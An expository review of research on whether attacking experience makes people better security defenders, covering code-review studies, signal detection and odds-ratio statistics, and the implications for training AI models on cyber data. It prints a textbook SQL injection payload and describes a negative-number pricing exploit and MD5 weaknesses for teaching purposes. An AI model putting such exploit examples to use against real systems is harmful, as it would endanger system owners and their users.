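# Does experience of attacking help people defend? Studies of code reviewers, security analysts and hackers, and what they imply for AI models

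## The question and how a study of people can answer it

Computer security work divides roughly into attack and defence. Attackers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that can be used to cause harm, and write exploits, which are working inputs or programs that use those flaws. Many attackers work legally, such as the penetration testers whom organizations pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. Defenders check code for flaws, watch networks for intruders and decide which warnings to act on. Many security professionals believe that people need to know how to attack in order to defend well.

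The belief is well established in teaching. The 2017 guidelines for university cybersecurity degrees, quoted in Kranch's *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019), describe the study of hacking techniques as "often a good way to develop stronger defensive cyber skills". Jones & Bartlett Learning (2025), a textbook publisher, tells professors that the most secure networks will be those looked after by someone who knows how to break in. Researchers make a similar case for their own work. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) says that research on new attacks helps the people who design defences see better where attackers can get in.

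Kranch, writing from the United States Military Academy, argues the point at length. He took 116 core concepts from published curriculum frameworks and checked which ones are taught in attack-based courses, where students break into practice systems, and which in defence-based courses, where they apply security principles through guided procedures and checklists. Attack material covered 103 of the concepts and defence material 110, with 97 in both. Since defence covered slightly more, his argument rests mainly on psychology. He argues that students who attack learn to trace a path from one weak point to the next until they reach something valuable, while students who defend learn to protect a list of assets. He also thinks students enjoy attacking more and so keep learning after the course ends. He did not measure whether students who learned by attacking went on to defend better.

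The idea has long had critics. Dawson (2005), in the mailing-list post *Re: Hacking: As American as Apple Cider*, quoted an essay by Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls. Ranum complained that a stock of exploits becomes useless as soon as everyone has patched the holes, and thought the time better spent learning to design secure systems. The Shostack + Friends Blog (2008) argued that most people cannot follow the advice to "think like an attacker", just as they could not think like a professional chef if told to. *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity* (Hamman and Hopkinson, 2016) called the usual definition, the ability to think like a hacker, simplistic, and said that it leaves teachers unsure what students should be able to do at the end. Kranch agrees with Ranum that particular tools and techniques date quickly, but they disagree about whether practice at attacking teaches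 anything that remains useful once the particular exploits stop working.

The same disagreement now bears on AI models, because developers choose what their models learn from. Baptista reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues take the opposite view in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). The abilities needed for attacking and defending overlap heavily. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders preferential access to AI, gives the example of automated penetration testing, which finds weaknesses that a defender can repair or an attacker can exploit. Studies of people cannot settle what happens inside a model, but the belief that learning to attack helps with defending comes from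 experience with people.

### Three things that go by the name of experience

General experience means years of programming, reviewing or holding a job, whether or not the work involves security. A programmer who has reviewed billing software for fifteen years has it, though she may never have thought about attackers. Security knowledge means knowing how attacks work and how to prevent them. A lecturer has it if he can explain SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and careless code runs them, and can list the standard remedies, even if he has never tried the attack. Offensive experience is practice at finding and exploiting weaknesses, which people get from penetration testing, hacking contests and bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. A student who has programmed for only two years has it if she spends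 her weekends on bug bounties.

Most people acquire these together over a career. Someone who has tested systems for a living for ten years has all of them, so researchers who ask only for "years in security" cannot tell which one made the difference. A study in which long-serving programmers did no better than beginners would provide little evidence about hackers, and if penetration testers did well, it might be only because they had heard of the flaw.

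The popular phrase "security mindset" further blurs the distinction between knowledge and practice. Schneier, in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, describes people who cannot enter a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. His own example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. His first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police. He also says that people with this mindset need not exploit the weaknesses they notice. On his account, the mindset is closer to knowledge, or perhaps temperament, than to practice. Kranch asserts that it develops only through repeated practice at getting around a system's defences. That may be right, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

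### What defenders have to do

Defence, like experience, covers several skills. In security code review, a person reads source code to find vulnerabilities, ideally before anyone has attacked the program. The evidence is the code itself, which the reviewer can usually reread, and the hard part is seeing what an unexpected input would do. Someone who writes exploits already does much of this, since they have to find a flaw before they can use it.

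Network defenders have to judge which events are actual threats and which are normal traffic, work out what kind of threat they face and decide how to respond, according to *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability* (Cooke, 2019), a thesis on the tools they use. A login at three in the morning may be a thief with a stolen password or an employee on a night shift. Having carried out attacks might help a defender guess what an intruder would do next, but it wouldn't help them know which employees work nights.

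Alert triage starts a step later, after software has raised warnings. Analysts in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks, decide which warnings to investigate and which to close. Much of their skill may be knowing which tool often raises false alarms and which server always behaves oddly on Mondays. Psychologists call it transfer when learning one task improves performance at another. There is no reason to expect the same amount of transfer from hacking to all of these jobs, so a result from code review is weak evidence about triage.

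### Finding more flaws is not the same as being better at it

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 pieces of code. Ten contain a vulnerability, 90 are clean, and nobody tells the reviewers how many flaws to expect.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged, of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Clean items flagged, of 90 | 45 | 9 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False alarm rate | 0.50 | 0.10 |
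| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.42 | +0.64 |

The hit rate is the share of real flaws that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items they flag. Reviewer A finds more flaws but also flags half of the clean code. Someone who flagged items by tossing a coin would raise as many false alarms and still find about five of the ten flaws.

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates a reviewer's skill from their readiness to raise an alarm. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains it with people trying to recognize faces they have seen before, and the same reasoning applies to code. Each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed items arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, because clean code can look odd and a dangerous line can look ordinary. The reviewer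 flags any item that arouses more suspicion than a personal threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures skill as the difference between the average suspicion aroused by flawed items and by clean ones, in standard deviations. Response bias is how readily the reviewer raises an alarm, whatever their skill, and it depends on where they set the threshold.

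The arithmetic is short:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. For reviewer A, d′ is 0.84 − 0, or 0.84. For reviewer B, it is 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28. A reviewer with a d′ of zero could not tell flawed from clean at all. As Stanislaw and Todorov define c in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), it is negative for a person who leans towards raising the alarm and positive for one who leans against it.

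B is therefore better at telling flawed items from clean ones, while A flags items more readily. The model predicts that if A became as cautious as B and flagged only a tenth of the clean items, A would catch about three of the ten flaws. If B flagged as readily as A, B would catch nine. An employer worried about missed flaws might still prefer A's current results, but would do better to ask B to flag more.

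Accuracy alone would not have resolved this. A is right about 53 of the 100 items and B about 86, but a reviewer who flagged nothing would be right about 90. Averaging a person's accuracy on the two kinds of item helps with that problem but still misleads. Wixted shows this with two imaginary people who have the same d′ of 2.0 and differ only in how readily they say yes, yet score 84% and 74% on such an average.

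A study needs to count false alarms as well as the flaws people find, because the detection rate alone can't show why their performance changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that when a person's detection rate falls, a loss of sensitivity would raise false alarms, whereas a more cautious threshold for reporting would lower them. Training in attack might sharpen people's judgement or simply make them suspicious of everything, and either would raise the detection rate.

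However, d′ is a pure measure of skill only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both flawed and clean items, with the same spread in each. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as especially doubtful, and researchers cannot test it from yes-or-no answers alone. d′ also cannot be calculated when someone raises no false alarms or catches every flaw, because z is then infinite. Researchers commonly replace a rate of zero with half an item divided by the number of items (0.5/90 for the clean code here). Such corrections matter when a test contains only a few flaws, because perfect scores are then common.

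### Odds ratios and results that miss significance

Many studies of defenders report an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as how many times more likely one group is to succeed. Suppose ten hackers and ten other programmers each look for one flaw, and eight of the hackers and five of the others find it. The odds of success are 8 to 2 for the hackers, which is 4, and 5 to 5 for the others, which is 1. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 1, or 4, but the hackers were only 1.6 times as likely to succeed (80% against 50%). The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when success is rare in both groups. Studies of experience often give an odds ratio per year, which multiplies with each added year, so a ratio of 1.05 per year becomes about 1.63 over ten years.

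The imaginary hackers' lead is not statistically significant by the usual standard. If hacking made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about a third of the time (a p-value of 0.35 on Fisher's exact test), and researchers normally want less than one time in twenty. This doesn't show that hacking does not help, because the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from an odds ratio of about 0.55 to about 29. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from a moderate handicap to an enormous advantage. A null result is useful only when its interval is narrow enough to exclude effects that would matter in practice. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 50%, a study would need about 40 people in each group. Samples of that size are hard to get because security professionals are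 expensive and busy.

### What each design can show about cause

The easiest design to run is correlation within a group. Researchers ask a set of reviewers or analysts about their backgrounds, give them all the same task and see whether the ones with more experience do better. This shows whether experience and performance are correlated among people like those in the sample. If everyone in the sample has between two and five years of experience, even a real effect may be hard to detect.

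Comparing experts with novices gives a much wider contrast and is a good way to find out what skilled people do differently. But the groups differ in nearly everything. Compared with students, professional hackers are probably older, have written more code, know the tools better and have read about more kinds of flaw, so any gap in results reflects all the differences between the groups combined.

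Both designs also suffer from self-selection, which is unusually serious here because people tend to take up hacking by choice. Kranch recommends attack exercises partly because students find them exciting, and he praises an introductory hacking course whose motto is "Try Harder" and whose students learn to expect repeated failure. If he is right on both points, hacking attracts curious people and keeps the stubborn ones. Both traits would presumably help anyone reading code for flaws, whether or not they had ever written an exploit. Schneier's people who "just can't help it" may have had the habit before they touched a computer. The habit could then have both led them into hacking and made them good defenders, without hacking having improved their defending. Selection could also work in the opposite direction, since someone who loves breaking into things may be bored by a queue of alerts.

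Researchers can adjust for differences they measure, for instance by comparing people with the same number of years of programming experience, but hardly for traits they didn't measure.

Experimenters can deal with this by randomly assigning people to learn by attacking or by defending, so that talent, curiosity and prior knowledge are evenly spread between the groups on average, and then giving everyone the same defensive task. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the teaching. Comparing an attack course with no course would show only that teaching helps, so the comparison should be with a defence course of the same length. The final test should not favour material that only one group has practised.

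Experimenters can't randomly assign people to ten years of penetration testing. They can give students a few hours or weeks of instruction and test them soon afterwards, which provides good evidence about the effects of a course but much weaker evidence about the effects of a career.

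## Years of experience and missed vulnerabilities: hired reviewers, industrial developers and the Chromium project

General experience is the easiest kind to study, because employers can see years of experience on a CV and large software projects record every review a developer takes part in. It also makes sense to check it before looking at hackers. If years of programming were enough to make people good at finding vulnerabilities, a hacker might find more than other developers simply because they had spent more time with code.

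### Thirty hired reviewers

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to read the source code of a small web application and report its security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection; cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in other visitors' browsers; and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended.

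These are among the best-known flaws in web security, and the reviewers knew they were looking for security flaws, which has helped people find them in other experiments. Even so, nobody found all seven. Most did poorly, results varied widely between reviewers, and neither experience nor education correlated with how well they did.

An experiment with 30 people can easily miss a real effect, though. Even a measured correlation of zero between experience and performance would have had a 95% confidence interval of about −0.36 to +0.36. The true correlation would need to be nearly 0.5 for a sample this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Years of experience are therefore unlikely to largely determine how well people review, but they could still help moderately. Reviewers were also scored out of only seven, so a single lucky find raises a reviewer's score a lot.

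Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Differences in response bias, or how readily each person raises an alarm, would produce this pattern. Greater skill alone is an unlikely explanation, because it should help people dismiss harmless code as well as spot dangerous code. Suppose an application contains seven flaws and 70 harmless places that might look suspicious, and three reviewers have the same skill (d′ = 1.5).

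| | Cautious reviewer | Middling reviewer | Eager reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless places flagged | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| False reports, of 70 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Real flaws found, of 7 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The eager reviewer finds more than three times as many flaws as the cautious one without being any better at telling flaws from harmless code. Effort might also explain the pattern, since someone who read twice as much of the application would probably report more of everything. The Berkeley data cannot settle which it was. To calculate d′, the researchers would have needed to know how many harmless places each reviewer considered, and nobody can count those when people read a whole application freely. (The 70 in the example is invented.)

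The number of flaws someone reports depends partly on how willing they are to mention a suspected flaw and how long they keep reading. If those habits have little to do with years of experience, they would make any link between experience and skill harder to detect.

Experiments on writing secure code are no more consistent than studies of reviewing it. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes two. Acar and colleagues gave 307 GitHub users programming tasks such as storing credentials, and found that the security of their code varied with their years of experience. Naiakshina and colleagues had developers write code to store passwords, and found that years of Java experience had no significant effect on its security. They also noted that people who understood the security concepts did not always produce a secure solution.

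*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) also found no link between developers' experience and how securely they used AI coding assistants, but the evidence is very thin. Only two participants caught security issues that the instructions had not mentioned. They differed in seniority, and one had trained before AI tools arrived and the other with them. The researchers concluded that experience level does not reliably predict who will use AI securely. They thought that specific security knowledge and the habit of raising security in instructions to the assistant mattered more.

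Two successes are too few to conclude much about experience either way. Even if people in one of two equal-sized groups were three times as likely to succeed, each group would have one of the two successes about three times in eight.

### Judging a tool's warnings

Many companies help developers find flaws with a static analysis tool, a program that scans source code without running it and prints a warning wherever it detects a possible flaw. Some warnings are false, so a developer has to decide which to act on. Baca, Petersen and colleagues (2009), in *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities*, tested how well developers in industry could do this, using real vulnerabilities and an advanced tool of the time. Several companies' security procedures assumed that any developer could recognize a warning about a genuine threat.

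The average developer did no better than chance. Developers who had used static analysis tools before gave more than twice as many correct answers, and those who also had security experience gave almost three times as many.

The baseline score cannot have been much above a third of the maximum, since it almost triples. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would get about half right, so either the developers were choosing among more than two answers, or those without relevant experience did worse than chance.

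Security experience also contributed less than "tripled" might suggest. It can have improved results by less than 50% for people who already knew the tools, because it took them from more than double the baseline to less than triple. That would still be a valuable improvement, but familiarity with the tools made the larger difference. Someone who has worked through hundreds of warnings presumably learns, without having to attack anything, which types are usually false and how to trace the tool's analysis from one line of code to the next.

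Self-selection could explain part of the gap, since the developers who had used these tools may already have cared more about flaws. "Security experience" could mean a training course, a job fixing vulnerabilities or some hacking, and Baca and colleagues do not report a separate result for hacking.

Even now, people with years of development experience may never have used such tools. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), researchers asked 24 people to judge security warnings with the help of two explanation tools. Fifteen had at least three years of professional development experience and 14 had never used a static analysis security tool, so at least five were in both groups. A researcher who recorded only years of work would have classed those five as experienced, although they lacked the specific experience that mattered most in Baca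 and colleagues' experiment.

### Practised reviewers in the Chromium OS project

Large open-source projects keep records of their code reviews, so researchers can study real reviews without setting up an artificial experiment. In Chromium OS, an operating system whose development Google leads, other developers have to approve each change before it joins the main code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 of the project's reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. It used a case-control design, a method from medicine in which researchers look back for differences between people who have a disease and people who don't.

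To find reviews that had caught a vulnerability, the researchers searched the comments on 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 security-related words, then read the promising comments by hand. They kept a review only if the reviewer had pointed out a vulnerability, the code did look vulnerable, and the code's author had accepted the point or made the change.

To find reviews that had missed a security defect, the researchers took 239 defects that developers had later fixed and traced the repaired code back to the changes that had introduced them. Because the researchers chose reviews by whether they had caught or missed a defect, the totals do not show what share of defects Chromium OS reviewers usually catch.

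They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of catching a defect when the other factors stay the same. To their surprise, developers who had taken part in more reviews were more likely to miss the defect.

The odds ratio was 0.99 for each additional review, a small effect that can add up because some reviewers had done several hundred. If the ratio held throughout, 100 more reviews would reduce the odds of catching a vulnerability to about 0.37 of their previous value. The direction of the effect is more reliable than this very rough figure. Rounding alone means the figure could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.61, and the model allowed the effect to change as experience grew, so no single ratio describes it fully.

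Experience with the file under review had the opposite effect. Paul and colleagues measured the share of a file's earlier reviews that each reviewer had taken part in. The odds of catching the defect were 1.83 times as high for a reviewer who had taken part in all of them as for one who had taken part in none. The odds also rose slightly with the number of reviews the reviewer and the code's author had done together. According to the model, someone who has done 30 reviews, all on one file, is more likely to catch a defect there than someone who has done 300 elsewhere in the project.

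The study's measure of experience counts only work on Chromium OS, so an engineer who joined last month after twenty years at another company appears as a beginner. Developers who had reviewed a lot had also usually written a lot of code for the project, and the two measures were so closely correlated that Paul and colleagues kept only the number of reviews. The extra misses might therefore reflect long service on the project rather than reviewing in particular.

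Paul and colleagues suggest several reasons why heavy reviewers might miss more vulnerabilities, without choosing between them. One is that heavy reviewers may have less time for each change. The model included the length of the review, and longer reviews caught slightly more, but length meant the time from the start of the review to its end. A reviewer might spend only five minutes on a review that stays open for a week, so haste remains a possible explanation.

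Fatigue is another possible explanation. A tired reviewer might not notice that a line is dangerous, which would be a loss of sensitivity, or might notice something odd and let it pass, which would be a shift in response bias. To tell these apart, researchers would also need data on false alarms, meaning how often experienced reviewers objected to harmless code, but every change in the comparison contained a defect.

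The explanation most relevant to hacking is that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to recognize vulnerabilities. Reviewers seem to get little practice at it. *A security perspective on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that only about 1% of review comments in the related Chromium browser project dealt with security.

Practice at finding ordinary bugs may not make up for this. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015) studied 374,686 bugs and 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium for *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* and found only a weak association between them. Relative to their size, the files with the most bugs were not the files with the most vulnerabilities.

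### Whether experienced reviewers get the harder changes

If Chromium OS developers sent their most difficult changes to experienced reviewers, those reviewers could have missed more defects even if they were better at the job. Similarly, the best surgeon in a hospital may lose more patients than a junior colleague because the best surgeon gets the most dangerous operations.

The browser project steers some risky changes towards particular people. Chromium's *SECURITY OWNERS*, a file in the browser's source code, lists developers who can do security reviews. It requires such a review for any change to the messages between the browser's processes, because a mistake there could let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier that confines untrusted code. The file also urges reviewers to ask one another for help, because "the only way to learn is from experience". The rule makes the surgeon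 explanation plausible, but it concerns security specialists in the browser project and doesn't show that Chromium OS developers sent harder changes to whoever had done the most reviews.

Paul and colleagues' model already accounts for several kinds of difficulty: the number of directories a change touches (which was closely correlated with the number of files and lines changed), how often developers had altered the file before, and how many branching paths the file's code contained. Reviewers missed more defects when a change was spread over more directories, with each extra directory multiplying the odds of catching a defect by 0.76. But the link between experience and missed defects remained after the model had taken all these factors into account. Reviewers were also slightly more likely to catch defects in files with more branching paths, contrary to what the surgeon explanation would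 suggest. Larger or more complicated changes therefore probably don't fully explain experienced reviewers' poor results.

The model did not account for the type of flaw, and that made an enormous difference to whether reviewers caught it.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
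| Poor coordination between tasks running at once | 109 | 13 |
| Weak control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues observed that reviewers tended to catch flaws visible in a few lines of code and miss those they could find only by running the program or understanding how distant parts of it worked together.

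Differences this large between types of flaw could make experience appear to matter when it doesn't. For example, veterans and newcomers might be equally skilled, both catching 89% of coordination flaws and 11% of input flaws, as in the table. If the veterans had 70 input flaws and 30 coordination flaws to find, and the newcomers had 30 input flaws and 70 coordination flaws, the veterans would catch about 34 of their 100 flaws and the newcomers about 66. An analyst who ignored the type of flaw would wrongly conclude that experience made people much worse at finding flaws.

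Paul and colleagues did not report whether veterans and newcomers faced different types of flaw, so this is only a possibility. Other researchers could check it using the published data and code, by comparing veterans and newcomers on the same type of flaw.

The way the study collected its cases may have exaggerated the differences between types of defect. The search words included "race", a common name for one kind of coordination flaw, and the names of several dangerous functions, so the search was bound to find comments about those problems. A reviewer who objects to a dangerous function may be objecting to code that no attacker could have exploited, but the missed defects came from a list of problems that developers had later recorded and fixed as security bugs. To some extent, then, the study compares different kinds of problem as well as good and bad reviews.

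The 374 missed cases also came from only 239 defects, because some defects developed over several changes. Each reviewer of those changes may have seen only a harmless-looking part of the problem.

Any changes between 2011 and 2019 in the project's code, or in how its developers discussed and recorded flaws, could also look like effects of experience. A developer's total number of reviews can only rise, so high totals are more common in the later years of the records, and the 18 factors that Paul and colleagues collected did not include the date of the review.

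Even with difficulty partly accounted for, Paul and colleagues found no sign that the people who have reviewed the most code catch the most security defects. This counts against the common assumption that they do, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that reviewing makes people worse at finding vulnerabilities.

### Experience with earlier security fixes

In *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (2014), Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues used data from the Chromium browser to test "Linus' Law", the open-source principle that bugs become easy to find when enough people look at the code. They combined records of 159,254 reviews and 185,948 code changes with 667 vulnerabilities found after release.

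Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Troublesome or important files probably attract more reviewers, so this doesn't mean that the extra reviewers did harm. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had helped review earlier vulnerability fixes. A developer who reviews such a fix sees a real flaw in the project's own code and the change that removes it.

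The surgeon explanation cannot easily account for this second result. If the project sends its riskiest code to people with security experience, the files they review should contain more vulnerabilities than average, but Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues found fewer. Assigning reviewers this way would therefore have led the researchers to underestimate the benefit of security experience. However, the list of security reviewers comes from a later version of the browser than the one the researchers studied, so the same rule may not have applied at the time.

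The result is promising, but it has other possible explanations and is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would give. Developers who help fix vulnerabilities may be unusually careful, or may work mainly on parts of the browser with stricter procedures. The study also compared whole files, so a file could have had a reviewer with security experience who never saw the change that introduced the flaw.

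This finding is compatible with Paul and colleagues' result. Paul and colleagues counted every review a developer had done, and if the browser's 1% rate is any guide, almost all of those would have had little to do with security. Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues looked specifically at reviews done for security. A developer could have done hundreds of reviews without doing any of that kind.

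Familiarity with the code seems to matter for developers too. In *When a patch goes bad*, Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server back to 124 changes made over 17 years. A change was twice as likely to have contributed to a vulnerability when its author was new to that code.

### Practice close to the task

The kinds of experience associated with better results were all close to the task. In Baca and colleagues' experiment, participants who had used static analysis tools did better, and those who also had security experience did better still. Experience with the same file was associated with better results in Chromium OS, as was experience with earlier vulnerability fixes in the Chromium browser. General experience did not predict success among the Berkeley reviewers, and in Chromium OS it was associated with more missed defects.

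None of these studies measured how much practice participants had at exploiting vulnerabilities. A developer who reviews a fix gains security knowledge and may read a description of the attack, but does not have to carry it out. Some of the 30 Berkeley reviewers or Baca and colleagues' developers may have been keen hackers, but the results do not distinguish them from the other participants.

Experience of hacking might help people find the flaws that the Chromium OS reviewers found hardest to spot. The reviewers missed 72 of 81 failures to check input, and Paul and colleagues thought people might need to run the code to find flaws of this type. Someone who writes exploits spends much of their time sending programs unexpected input and watching what happens. But in these studies, the practice closely related to the task that helped was defensive work, such as judging warnings and reviewing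 fixes. Data on years of experience cannot show whether practice at attacking would carry over to that work.

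## Recognizing a known attack pattern in code: two review experiments

The Chromium OS records cannot show why reviewers missed so many failures to check input, because the reviewers were all reading different code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues at the University of Zurich wrote the code themselves and gave 146 people versions that differed only in the flaw. Of these reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience.

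### The same mistake in two forms

The program, about 140 lines of Java, managed employees' vacations. Participants read it on a website that resembled a popular review tool, and knew only that the researchers wanted to improve code review. The website randomly gave 80 of them a version open to SQL injection. Simplified, the dangerous line was:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employeeID + "'"
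```

The program pastes whatever the user types as an employee ID into a command for the database. Someone who types 17 gets the record of employee 17. Someone who types `' or '1'='1` turns the command into this:

```
SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '' or '1'='1'
```

No employee has a blank ID, but '1' always equals '1', so the condition is true for every row and the database returns every employee's record.

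The other 66 participants got a version with a flaw in the way it priced extra vacation days:

```
cost = daysToBuy * priceMultiplier * 10
```

An employee can buy a negative number of days. If the multiplier is 2, five days cost 100 and minus five days cost −100, so the company pays the employee.

Both versions of the program are open to attack because they use what the user typed without first making sure it is safe. But SQL injection is famous enough to appear in textbooks and a web comic, and a reviewer who has read about it can recognize a database command assembled from pieces of text. The negative-number attack has no such popular example, so a reviewer has to think of it unaided.

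In the first review, 52 of the 80 people whose code contained the injection flaw found it (65%), but only 14 of the 66 whose code contained the negative-number flaw did (21%). The paper's text gives the second figure as 18%, which does not match its counts.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had better reviewers. Braz and colleagues also planted a bug unrelated to security in both versions. Of the reviewers whose code contained the injection, 49% found this bug, compared with 56% of those whose code contained the negative number, a difference that chance could easily produce. The reviewers who mostly missed the negative number therefore seem to have read the code about as carefully as the other group.

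The two flaws differ in more than how well known they are. A database command stands out in a page of Java, while a multiplication looks like any other multiplication. Some reviewers may also have thought that whoever built the web form should deal with negative numbers. The experiment used only one example of each kind of flaw, so it shows that the choice of flaw made a large difference but not which feature of the flaw was responsible. To isolate the effect of knowing an attack, researchers would have to show the same flaw to people who had learned about the attack and people who had not.

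### What a warning changed

Reviewers might miss vulnerabilities only because they are thinking about something else. To test this, Braz and colleagues told participants after the first review that the study was about security, and asked about their knowledge and habits. The researchers then warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who had not found it to look again.

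| | SQL injection (80 people) | Negative number (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The warning helped with both flaws. Thirteen of the 28 people who had missed the injection now found it, and many of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Only seven of the 52 who had missed the negative number found it.

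Inattention was probably not the main reason for the gap between the flaws, because the gap remained large after the warning. Among the remaining reviewers, 46% of those with the injection found it, compared with 13% of those with the negative number. These figures probably understate the difference, because the people best at spotting injections had already found theirs and left the comparison. Two-thirds of the people with the negative number never found it, even though they knew that the 145 lines of code contained a vulnerability.

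Eight people who missed the negative number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, and they may have stopped looking once they found it. Even if all eight had found the vulnerability, the success rate after the warning would have been 15 out of 52, or 29%, still well below 46%.

The experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. No one who missed the ordinary bug on the first reading reported it on the second, which suggests that rereading alone did little. However, people hunting for a vulnerability may have ignored other bugs.

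### Which reviewers succeeded

Braz and colleagues used logistic regression to test what predicted finding the flaws in the first review. Apart from the type of flaw, two habits predicted success: actively considering vulnerabilities while writing code and reviewing code often during the previous year. Each step up the answer scale multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9 for considering vulnerabilities and about 2.6 for reviewing often. Years of experience as a professional developer had no significant effect.

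The result for frequent reviewing seems to contradict the Chromium OS data, in which developers who had done more reviews missed more defects. But the Zurich experiment measured how often people had recently reviewed code, while the Chromium OS data counted all the reviews a developer had done on that project. The Zurich experiment also avoids the problem of experienced reviewers getting harder code. However, the link with frequent reviewing did not reappear in the team's next experiment, so it may have been due to chance.

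The null results in this regression deserve even less weight. It included 24 factors and only 66 successes, whereas a common rule of thumb is to have about ten successes per factor. For familiarity with vulnerabilities, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to about 30, so the data are compatible with familiarity greatly reducing the odds of success or greatly increasing them.

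Simpler tests gave clearer results. Among the people given code with the injection, those who were familiar with vulnerabilities, had taken security courses or kept up with security information were more likely to find it. Most measures of knowledge and habits also differed between the people who found the negative number and those who never did, although familiarity with vulnerabilities did not. Braz and colleagues ran many such tests, so a few would probably have come out significant by chance.

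The participants' explanations suggest they found the two flaws in different ways. People who spotted the injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had experience or knowledge of it. One called it "literally school example of SQL Injection". People who spotted the negative-number flaw more often described a routine, such as checking every value that comes from a user. A reviewer can follow such a routine without thinking of a particular attack.

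### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

In their next experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) varied the instructions but not the flaws. They gave 150 people 160 lines of Java for registering website users, always with the same two vulnerabilities.

One was in the error handling. If a database command failed, the program wrote the whole command to an error log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. Anyone who could read the log could read the password.

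The other was the use of MD5, an old hashing method, to protect stored passwords. Hashing turns a password into a scrambled string that should be impractical to turn back. MD5 is very fast, so an attacker who steals the strings can test huge numbers of guesses against them.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of these also got a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, which the researchers adapted from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The other group's had seven, all relevant to the code under review.

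| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across the three instructed groups, 46% found the password in the log and 62% found the use of MD5. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, though the 3% for the uninstructed group is one person out of 33, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%.

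Earlier work had found similar results. Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues (2014), in *It's the Psychology Stupid*, showed 47 people, mostly professional developers, six short pieces of vulnerable code and scored their answers from 0 to 2. Participants averaged 0.31 when given no hint of a problem, 0.90 when asked whether the code could produce unexpected results, and 1.10 when told that it had a security flaw. Everyone received the hints in that order, so some of the improvement could have come from growing suspicion or practice. The Zurich researchers avoided this problem by giving each person only one set of instructions.

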